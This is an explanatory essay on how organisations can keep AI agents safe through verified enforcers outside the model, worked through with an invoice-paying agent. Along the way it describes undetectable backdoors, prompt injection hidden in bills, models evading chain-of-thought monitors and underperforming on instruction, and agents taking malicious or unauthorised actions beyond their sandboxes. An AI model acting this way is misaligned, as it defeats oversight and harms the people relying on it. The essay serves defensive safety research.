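# Relying on Externally Enforced Invariants When an AI Model Cannot Be Inspected

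## What it means to rely on a check outside the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by sending messages or paying bills. Before an organisation gives an agent access to anything of value, it needs reasons to believe that the arrangement is safe enough. It can set these out in an assurance argument, which is a structured case that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence and assumptions the case depends on.

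The evidence can be about the model, as when a developer tests its behaviour or reads its written reasoning. It can also be about an enforcer, which is ordinary code or hardware that sits between the model and the world and permits or refuses each action the model proposes. The enforcer decides by a written rule called the policy. An enforced invariant is a condition that the enforcer keeps true at every step, whatever the model proposes.

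Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads incoming bills, matches them to orders and requests payments from the bank. The company's policy allows payments only to payees on a list, up to €10,000 per payment and €50,000 per day. The company could instruct the model to respect these limits and then collect evidence that it does. Or it could give the bank credentials to a small separate program that checks every request and makes only the payments the policy allows.

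### Why inspection of a model may not settle the matter

Security engineers knew the limits of testing long before neural networks came into wide use. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The Air Force and others had employed "tiger teams" to try to break into such systems. A team that succeeds has found a flaw, but Anderson wrote that when a team fails, all one can state is that the system's security is unknown. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, also described a threat that tests are unlikely to catch, in which a programmer leaves a "trap door" in an application and a confederate later opens it with a unique string of input characters.

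A neural network can have a backdoor hidden in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some networks no efficient inspection can find the backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside provider to train a loan classifier. The provider delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one.

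One of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions works on any classifier. The provider adds a routine that treats each input as a message with a digital signature attached and overrides the output whenever the signature is valid. An auditor who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the override. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of cryptography rests on the same assumption. The construction is not meant to hide the routine from an auditor who reads the weights, but even that auditor could not produce an input that triggers it.

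Their other construction defeats the auditor who has the weights and the training data as well. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) ).

An honest provider draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then learns the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest provider runs the same algorithm on the same data and tampers only with the random draws. Its vectors look normally distributed but have a hidden regularity along a secret direction, so adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses each cosine's sign and flips the classification. To tell these vectors from honestly drawn ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in lattices. Post-quantum cryptography relies on that task being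 hard. A similar construction, for networks with the common ReLU activation, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

These are small networks whose first layer keeps the random weights the provider sampled. Large language models are trained at length after random initialisation, which is partly why Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept. The result still shows that no efficient detector works on every network, unless the cryptographic assumptions fail. They concluded that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without having to detect them.

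Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on this pessimism. Many backdoors enter a model through poisoned data, which are training examples labelled according to the attacker's secret trigger rule. Kaneko proved that an attacker cannot protect such a rule cryptographically. The model learns the rule from the poisoned examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training procedure. The proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker plants through the randomness of training or writes directly into the weights, which are the methods Goldwasser and colleagues used. It also assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and recovering a rule from those is a different task from detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

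To monitor large models, developers rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the model's release, reports a "substantial decrease" in how useful this text is for monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was present, the model sometimes cut its reasoning short and occasionally escaped detection. When instructed to, it could underperform on a test without alerting monitors built to detect underperformance. It can also do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor only its actions to judge. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

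The text may become even less useful. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who fear that Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, will lead other companies to build models with completely opaque reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its own chain of thought.

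Another difficulty is that models often recognise tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card for its model Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of such recognition, which is "not always verbalized". Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, found that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Partly for that reason, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

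Developers have reached favourable conclusions about their models using these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeats an assessment that the company's Fable 5 model poses very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning properties in Opus 5. These conclusions may well be right. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong essay about an earlier Anthropic model, argues that nothing in that card shows the model to be unsafe, but that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods warrant. An assurance argument based on such conclusions has the same weakness.

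### Three kinds of compromise

A cautious analyst therefore assumes that the model is compromised, meaning that it proposes the worst actions available to it. A model can become compromised in at least three ways.

An outsider can inject instructions into material the model reads. The invoice agent might open a bill with instructions in the small print to send the balance to a new account. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra when the attacker has 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. A fraudster who can send a bill every day has more than 15 attempts.

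Someone with access to the training process or the stored weights can tamper with the model so that the invoice agent pays bills correctly for years, until one arrives that contains the attacker's trigger.

Training can also give a model aims that nobody intended, which it may act on without any outsider prompting it. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute could not yet tell how much Astra's behavior was due to suspecting a simulation. Overeagerness to finish the assigned task may explain such behavior better than a hidden plan, but if a model empties a company's account, the company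 loses the money whatever the cause.

Evidence against one kind of compromise does little against the others. A model with strong resistance to injected text may still carry a backdoor, and a verified training run does not stop a forged invoice from redirecting the model later. An argument about the enforcer does not have to distinguish between them. Write a₁, a₂, a₃, … for the actions that the model proposes, and P for the condition that the enforcer must keep true. The claim then has the form

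for every sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …, P holds after every step.

Injected text, altered weights, unintended aims and honest mistakes can each affect which sequence the model produces, but the claim covers every possible sequence. It also still holds if a more capable model replaces the current one. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds this idea into the formal model behind its soundness theorem by representing the AI as a procedure with an empty body, which may return any action that the software interface can express.

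Unlike an external check, instructions to the model help only as far as the model follows them. In adversarial workplace tests, OpenAI found that Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%. The rate fell to 4.3% when OpenAI supplied a written policy on when to seek the user's approval.

### The reference monitor and the trusted base

A claim that assumes nothing about the model must rest entirely on the enforcer and its surroundings. Anderson had worked out what this requires when the adversaries are human. The Air Force wanted users to write and run their own programs on shared machines, and any user might be hostile. Anderson and his panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. An enforcer for an AI agent is a reference monitor with the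 model as the suspect program.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. First, it must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change it has no need to defeat it. Second, it must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that any programs allowed to run without it become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. For an AI agent, this requirement means complete mediation, in which every effect on the outside world passes through the mechanism before it happens. Third, the mechanism must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise, nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

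Anderson showed that a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, fell short of a reference monitor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write files. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not itself serve as the reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. The system was also open to tampering, and penetration teams had already broken into it several times. An AI agent behind a strict check can similarly bypass it if the agent also has a general-purpose tool that can reach the network by another route.

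Even a mechanism that meets all three requirements depends on other things. Anderson listed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The enforcer and such dependencies make up the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means only that its failure could make the claim false, even if the component is of poor quality.

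Moon and Varshney list the trusted base of their own system. It includes the policy, the definitions that connect their proof to the program, the assumption that every real effect passes through the checked interface, the code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions, and the tools that verify and compile the enforcer. It does not include the model, its prompts or its training. For the invoice agent, the trusted base would include the checking program, the payee list and the people who may edit it, the running total of the day's payments, the clock that decides when a new day begins, and the machine that runs all of this. It would also include the accounts department if the agent can add a payee by sending that department a plausible email.

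### The argument in outline

With these terms, the argument for relying on an enforcer has five premises:

1. The harm is expressible as a policy, a rule about actions and recorded facts that the enforcer can check.
2. Every effect on the outside world passes through the enforcer before it happens.
3. The enforcer permits an action only if the policy allows it.
4. The model cannot alter the enforcer, the policy or the records that the enforcer consults.
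5. Refusing an action leaves the system in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without harm.

Therefore the invariant holds for every behaviour of the model, and the harm that the policy describes does not occur.

For the invoice agent, let S be the total paid so far today, which starts at zero. The enforcer permits a payment of x euros only if the payee is on the list, x is positive and no greater than 10,000, and S + x is no greater than 50,000. It then adds x to S. If S was within the daily limit before a request, it is within the limit afterwards, because a permitted payment has passed the test on S + x and a refused one leaves S unchanged. By induction, which here uses no facts about the model, S never exceeds €50,000 on any day, however many requests the model makes and in whatever order.

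The argument depends instead on its premises, each of which is a factual claim about a particular system. Complete mediation fails if the agent can find a second route to the bank. The containment failures of 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, make this more than a theoretical worry. Refusing an invoice is fairly safe because it can wait for a person to review it, though a late payment may cost something. The invariant is also only as good as the policy it enforces. A compromised model could still pay listed suppliers €50,000 a day for goods that never arrived. That would be in-policy harm, which is damage done entirely by actions the policy permits.

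People who accept the form of this argument disagree about how much it can show. Moon and Varshney hold that once the enforcer is proved correct, the model is irrelevant to any harm that can be expressed as a rule about its actions. Others treat an enforcer as one imperfect safeguard among several, and want the assurance argument to state how much it reduces the risk. A third group holds that the argument still needs evidence about the model. OpenAI's position is close to this. It calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever against misalignment harm in large-scale deployment and sees no substitute for it.

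## The view that a proved enforcer makes the model irrelevant

Engineers can specify what a piece of ordinary code should do and prove that it does so on every input, but nobody can yet do this for the behaviour of a large language model. On the strongest view of enforcers, which builds on this difference, a proof about the enforcer is enough to establish which actions can happen, provided that every action must pass through it (complete mediation).

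Moon and Varshney compare such an enforcer with fail-safes in older branches of engineering. A reactor's control rods drop under gravity when operators lose active control, and a relief valve opens at its threshold pressure, whatever made the pressure rise. These devices work even when the system they protect has gone wrong. Safety methods that act on the model depend on some assumption about its learned behaviour, such as that its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Moon and Varshney argue that such assumptions become harder to verify as models become more capable, while a proof about the enforcer remains valid however capable the model is.

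They rank safety guarantees by the adversarial situations each covers. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs somebody tried, a distributional one covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal one covers every action the model can propose. They class red-teaming and monitoring of written reasoning as empirical. They also class ordinary sandboxes, which use the operating system to confine a program, as empirical because engineers audit them but do not prove them correct. Their example is Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade until 2026.

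This ranking is a fair comparison only when the methods address the same harm. A red-team exercise gives some evidence, however weak, about whether a model deceives its users, while a proof about payments gives none. Moon and Varshney accept this and restrict their claim to "boundary-enforceable" properties, which are conditions on the proposed action, its arguments, the resulting boundary event and the state of the system. A boundary event is the action or message that crosses to the outside world, as the enforcer records it. This restriction excludes truthfulness but, on their account, includes unauthorised network traffic, theft of the model's weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring software, because each of these has to cross the boundary to do damage.

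### How containment verification works

Their enforcer is part of an agentic framework, the software that carries out the actions specified in a model's output. The framework first converts the output into a typed action, which is one of a fixed list of kinds and has arguments of fixed types. For the invoice agent, the list might have a single entry, Pay(payee, amount). The model can write any text, but the enforcer receives only typed actions.

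Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the model as an empty procedure and specify only the type of value it returns. Verification researchers call such an arbitrary value "havoc". Because the value could be any action, the verifier accepts the proof only if it works for all of them. The proof also covers a model that chooses at random, because each run still produces some sequence of actions and the proof holds for every sequence.

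The enforcer itself becomes a transition system. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of boundary events, a starting state and a rule for moving from one state to the next. The notation

s —a/e→ s′

means that when the model proposes action a in state s, the enforcer may emit event e and move to state s′. For the invoice agent, s would hold the payee list and the day's total. When the agent proposes a permitted payment, e is that payment and s′ has a higher total. When it proposes a forbidden one, e is an event with no outside effect and the total stays where it was. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every single step must meet. Because the condition mentions e, it constrains what the enforcer sends to the bank as well as what it writes in its own log.

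The proof involves two such systems. One is an abstract specification, M, which captures the policy in a simple form. The other, I, models how the program operates. M might keep only the day's total, for example, while I keeps a list of payments and adds them up when it needs to. A relation R says which states of the two systems correspond. Here, a state of M would match a state of I when the total in M equals the sum of the list in I. A second relation, Q, matches their events. The implementation refines the specification if three conditions hold:

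1. The two starting states match under R.
2. Whenever two states match and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action that leads to a matching state and emits a matching event.
3. Whenever the step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, the corresponding step of I satisfies its policy Π_I.

An argument that establishes these conditions is called a refinement proof. The soundness theorem is that if M satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies Π_I at every step, whatever actions the model takes.

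The proof is a short induction. In any run of I, the model proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The starting states match by the first condition. If the states match before step i, then by the second condition M can take a step on the same action aᵢ after which the states match again. Repeating this builds a run of M alongside the run of I, with the same actions. Since M is safe for every sequence of actions, Π_M holds at each step of this run. By the third condition, Π_I then holds at each step of the run of I.

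Most of the work is therefore showing that the two premises hold for a particular program, and Dafny checks both. The theorem alone covers only events in the formal model. Moon and Varshney extend it to the real world in a corollary that assumes complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity.

The strength of the result depends on how narrow the list of actions is. If Pay is the only kind of action, no sequence of actions can delete a file through the enforcer, because no value in the list means "delete". If a developer adds "run this shell command", they may still be able to complete the proof, but it would show little more than that the agent ran commands, and a shell command can do almost anything. Moon and Varshney conclude that safety effort should move from training the model to designing the interface. That is attractive to an organisation that buys its models, since it controls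 the interface but not the training.

### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph of nodes that each do a piece of work and emit an action, which determines the node that runs next. They verified the loop that moves from node to node, with an interface of four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

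Proofs of this sort used to require months of expert labour, which has kept formal verification rare. Moon and Varshney had language models do most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the operational model and the refinement proof, then repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. Using untrusted models for the proof is reasonable because Dafny checks every step, but it cannot check whether a specification expresses what its users care about. A model that has read the code might write a specification that merely redescribes the code, which the code would trivially satisfy.

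They took two kinds of precaution against this. The first is an information barrier, by which the model that writes the safety property sees the interface and a template of properties but never the implementation. The second is a series of three gates before the final verification:

- The specification must parse and pass type-checking within 30 seconds.
- Dafny must reject a version of the proof from which the pipeline has stripped the substance. If the empty proof succeeds, the specification demands nothing.
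- Dafny must reject a version into which a language model has introduced a plausible modelling error.

They ran the pipeline four times, on two flows with and without the barrier. One flow reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the flows passed all three gates, and Dafny completed every final proof. Checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Dafny then compiled the verified code into Python, and the resulting program recorded only permitted events when they fed it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. This last check is a test, so it gives empirical evidence, which their own ranking places lowest.

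In the document-retrieval flow, the sensitive action is reading a document, which the agent should do only if the document is on an approved list. The property template had no field for documents read, only a field for tool calls and a list of approved tools. With the barrier in place, the model used the tool-call field for documents, so the condition "every tool call is on the approved list" meant that every document read was on the approved list. Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tools and left the tool-call field empty throughout. With no tool calls to check, the safety condition was vacuously true, whatever documents the agent read.

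Dafny verified this specification too, and it passed all three gates. The gates test whether the proof as a whole has content, which the rest of it did, but they do not test each safety condition separately. For the invoice agent, the equivalent mistake would be a proof that every transfer in the "transfers" log goes to a listed payee, in a system that records its payments in a different log. Moon and Varshney propose also checking, for each safety condition, that the system can reach a state in which the relevant record is not empty. That would catch this mistake, but not a condition that is wrong even though its record can be non-empty.

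They identify three ways in which a deployment can fail despite the method:

- The refinement proof may not go through, which Dafny detects by refusing it.
- Some real effect may bypass the events in the formal model.
- The policy may not capture what its authors intended.

Only the first of these shows up as an error message. The other two can occur even when the proof is complete and correct, so an assurance argument needs separate evidence against them. In addition, the theorem is about the operational model of the program, not the running Python, so an enforcer's proof may not describe what runs.

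The example is small. Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow because it is minimal, and they say the engineering test will be whether the method scales to frameworks with dozens of kinds of action and more complicated logic. The three rules are also simpler than most businesses would need, and none sets a monetary limit, for example.

### Policies with budgets and disclosure rules

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) presents a richer language for policies, intended for AI agents that test websites for security flaws. A client wants such an agent to attack the client's own servers vigorously and leave everyone else's alone, so training the model to refuse attacks would defeat the purpose. In the paper's example, the agent may send two types of read-only request to one company's subdomains, up to 10,000 requests in total, and may report its findings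 only to the operator's dashboard. A page on the tested site might contain hidden text that tells the agent to send its findings to a stranger. The enforcer can block that request without detecting the hidden text, because the stranger's server is out of scope.

An alignment contract is a policy with eight parts. The table shows each part and how the invoice policy might fill it in.

| Part | Meaning | Invoice agent |
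|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which targets the agent may act on | Payees on the list |
| Allow | Which kinds of effect it may have | Payments above zero and up to €10,000 |
| Forbid | Exceptions, which override "allow" | Payments in other currencies |
| Resources | What the contract counts | Euros |
| Cost | How much of a resource each event uses | The amount of the payment |
| Budget | The most the agent may use in total | €50,000 |
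| Flows | What information an event sends, and where | Invoice details, to the bank |
| Disclosure | Which information may go where | Invoice details to the bank only |

Each proposed event e arrives after a history of events e₁, …, eₙ that the enforcer has already permitted. The enforcer permits e only if it passes five checks:

1. The target of e is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect with these details.
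3. The contract does not forbid it.
4. For each resource r, cost_r(e) + cost_r(e₁) + … + cost_r(eₙ) ≤ B(r), where B(r) is the budget for r.
5. Every flow of information that e declares goes to a destination the disclosure rule permits.

Suppose the agent has already paid €46,000 today and requests €3,500 for a listed payee. The payee is in scope, the amount is under €10,000, and the new total of €49,500 is within the €50,000 budget, so the enforcer allows the payment. The agent then requests €1,000 for another listed payee. This request passes every check except the fourth, and the enforcer refuses it because it would bring the total to €50,500. The enforcer also refuses a €10 request for an unlisted payee, which fits the budget but fails the first check. A €500 request for a listed payee would still pass and bring the total to exactly €50,000.

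Costs in this system are non-negative whole numbers, so no event can reduce the running total. A compromised model could not free up budget by proposing a payment of minus €5,000. The total also never resets, because David and colleagues define budgets over a whole engagement and leave time windows to a future extension. To limit daily spending, the company would need either that extension or a new contract every day. The program that issues the new contract at midnight would then be part of the trusted base, since a model that could trigger it early would have a second €50,000 to spend.

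The enforcement theorem states that for every finite sequence of proposed events, the sequence that the enforcer lets through satisfies the contract. The proof uses the same induction that showed the invoice agent's daily total stays below €50,000, with five checks in place of the payment test. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem. David and colleagues also show that an enforcer can always decide whether a concrete event passes if its individual tests are computable. If the enforcer keeps running totals, the time needed for each decision does not grow with the length of the history.

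Large organisations usually have several policies, and the contracts have rules for combining them. If the company has a daily budget of €50,000 and the finance department sets a limit of €20,000, the combined contract uses the lower figure, permits only payees that both allow, and forbids whatever either forbids. Any history that satisfies the combined contract satisfies both originals. This works only if the two contracts count costs and information flows in the same way. If one counted euros and the other counted payments, the combination would drop one of the counts without warning.

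As with Moon and Varshney's result, the theorem applies to a real system only under an assumption about observation, which David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. It requires complete mediation of every kind of effect the contract covers, and in practice some software must also translate real activity into events correctly. For instance, an enforcer in the operating system's kernel can detect that an agent has opened an encrypted connection to a website, but not which type of request it then sends. A contract that distinguishes between request types therefore needs its enforcer placed before encryption. David and colleagues say that whoever deploys the system must meet these requirements, which Lean does not check. A proof about the contract also does not remove the limits set by what such an enforcer cannot observe, including the content of permitted messages.

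David and colleagues offer a more expressive policy than Moon and Varshney, but they prove their theorem about a mathematical function and do not build an enforcer. Moon and Varshney have simpler rules and a proof that extends further towards working code. To make the full argument for its invoice agent, a company would need to write a contract with budgets, implement it, and prove that the implementation refines it. Neither guarantee requires the agent to be useful. An enforcer that refused every request would satisfy every contract, since an empty history breaks no rule. David and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much useful activity survives under strict contracts.

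### The guaranteed-safe AI programme

Both projects belong to a broader research programme that aims to replace testing with proof wherever AI could do serious harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest case for it in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the AI does not write the checker.

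In their proposal, programs would carry such proofs, and secure hardware would not run any program without one. Physical machines would contain enforcers too. If a terrorist group asked an AI to help it release an engineered virus, neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones meant to disperse the virus would operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected verified conventional software to replace the neural networks in most powerful systems, once researchers could extract what the networks had learned. Containment verification is more modest, since it leaves the network unchanged and proves things only about the code around it.

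Tegmark and Omohundro claimed that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, partly on the basis of Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they inferred that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a malicious AGI may find that way. Their inference concerns whether a proof exists, but engineers also have to find it. One could in principle examine every reachable state of a finite machine, but the proof might be too long for any computer to store, so a system may be safe even if no proof of its safety is known. Proved systems may still fail if the axioms leave out something about the physical machine, which is why the proposal also covers tamper-detecting hardware and formal models of its behaviour.

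*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) turned these ideas into a general framework. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

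Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. They rate verifiers, for example, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. The framework does not prescribe how developers train or contain the AI, so an enforcer is one of several ways to meet it.

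This programme differs from the narrower claim about enforcers mainly in its use of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, a verifier can address only the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs. "No payment exceeds €10,000" is a condition on outputs, so the enforcer has all the information it needs to apply it. To prove a condition on outcomes, such as "The company never pays for goods that do not arrive", someone would have to describe suppliers, warehouses and delivery companies mathematically, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

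According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification that the verifier has proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The guarantee for the limit on daily payments has no such error term, because the limit refers only to the enforcer's own records. An enforcer thus avoids the hardest part of the larger programme because its guarantees don't cover consequences.

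Critics of the larger programme object that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. This last reply is weaker than the others, because a dangerous AI might have an accurate model in its weights, in a form that nobody can read or verify. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

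A second obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described this as a very high burden even for relatively simple properties of software, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. Later developments have supported this hope. Moon and Varshney used commercially available models to verify a small framework in 2026, and the leaders of the largest public project in this area came to expect that ordinary progress in AI would provide much of the necessary skill.

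That project is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems that could build world models and proofs, but ARIA cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he thought it more likely than not that no team would have been worth funding. ARIA decided to focus instead on open-source tools that general-purpose models could use to write and check formal proofs. According to ARIA's project page, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme.

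His successor, Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She writes that the programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised models to its tools, which it will apply first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This firewall would be an enforcer, but it would protect infrastructure from attackers in general rather than contain a particular AI. The tools are still being built, and the programme will end in late 2027. Nobody has yet shown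 a frontier model working under the kind of guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues defined.

Ammann also expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. Part of her programme therefore funds software to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such an audit would have to find errors like the safety condition about an empty list, which passed every automatic check in Moon and Varshney's experiment.

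## The view that an enforcer reduces risk by a stated amount

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft seldom treat a component as certain to work, even if someone has proved it correct. In their field, known as dependability, an enforcer is one layer of protection among several. An assurance argument that relies on an enforcer should include the probability that it is flawed and the amount of risk that remains with it in place.

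### Guarding an AI component or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this tradition to machine learning. Conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for AI. Engineers can instead treat the AI component as untrusted and guard it with less complex systems, some of which they can assure to a high standard by ordinary methods. Alternatively, they can collect evidence that the model itself is trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between these approaches and concentrate on the guarding end.

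A guard is harder to build when it has to perceive the world. To stop a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles, a guard must locate them, which is difficult without machine learning. The guard may therefore need an AI component, preferably one that works differently from the car's main system. The invoice agent's enforcer avoids this problem because it receives the payee and the amount as typed fields.

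*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that assurance should shift its focus from "safe AI" to "safe use of AI", the reverse of what tends to happen as systems come to contain more AI. A company that uses an agent for one purpose can list the harms the agent might cause, decide how often it could tolerate each, and work out from this how reliable each part of the system must be. Nobody can list the harms of a general-purpose model in this way without considering how it will be used.

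### The two-channel bound

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to estimate the remaining risk when a complex system has a simple backup. The idea came from the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so its assessors required it to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

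If both systems were merely reliable, it would be a mistake to multiply their failure probabilities. Experiments have shown that separately developed programs do not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, and both programs tend to fail on them. For example, suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails independently on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but they fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the 1 in a million that multiplying would give. The correct formula adds a covariance to the product. This covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both programs, and engineers can rarely estimate it.

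Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking a different question about the simple channel. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel B is perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Two numbers then describe the system:

- pfd_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand.
- pnp_B is the probability that B is not perfect.

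The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect. For a randomly selected demand,

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

= pfd_A × pnp_B.

The first line is an inequality because an imperfect B might still handle this demand correctly. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that if B has any flaw, it fails whenever A does.

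The third line is the independence step. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so if pfd_A is known, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the probability that A fails on a particular demand. Hard demands do not invalidate this step, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

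Giving a probability to a fact about a finished program may seem odd. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of B as a random draw from all the programs the same development process might have produced for the same problem. The number pnp_B is then the proportion of those programs that contain a critical flaw.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

Assessors know neither pfd_A nor pnp_B exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If they see A fail in testing, they may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so doubt B as well. The bound then becomes the average of pfd_A × pnp_B over all the pairs of values the assessors consider possible, which can be much larger than the product of the two averages.

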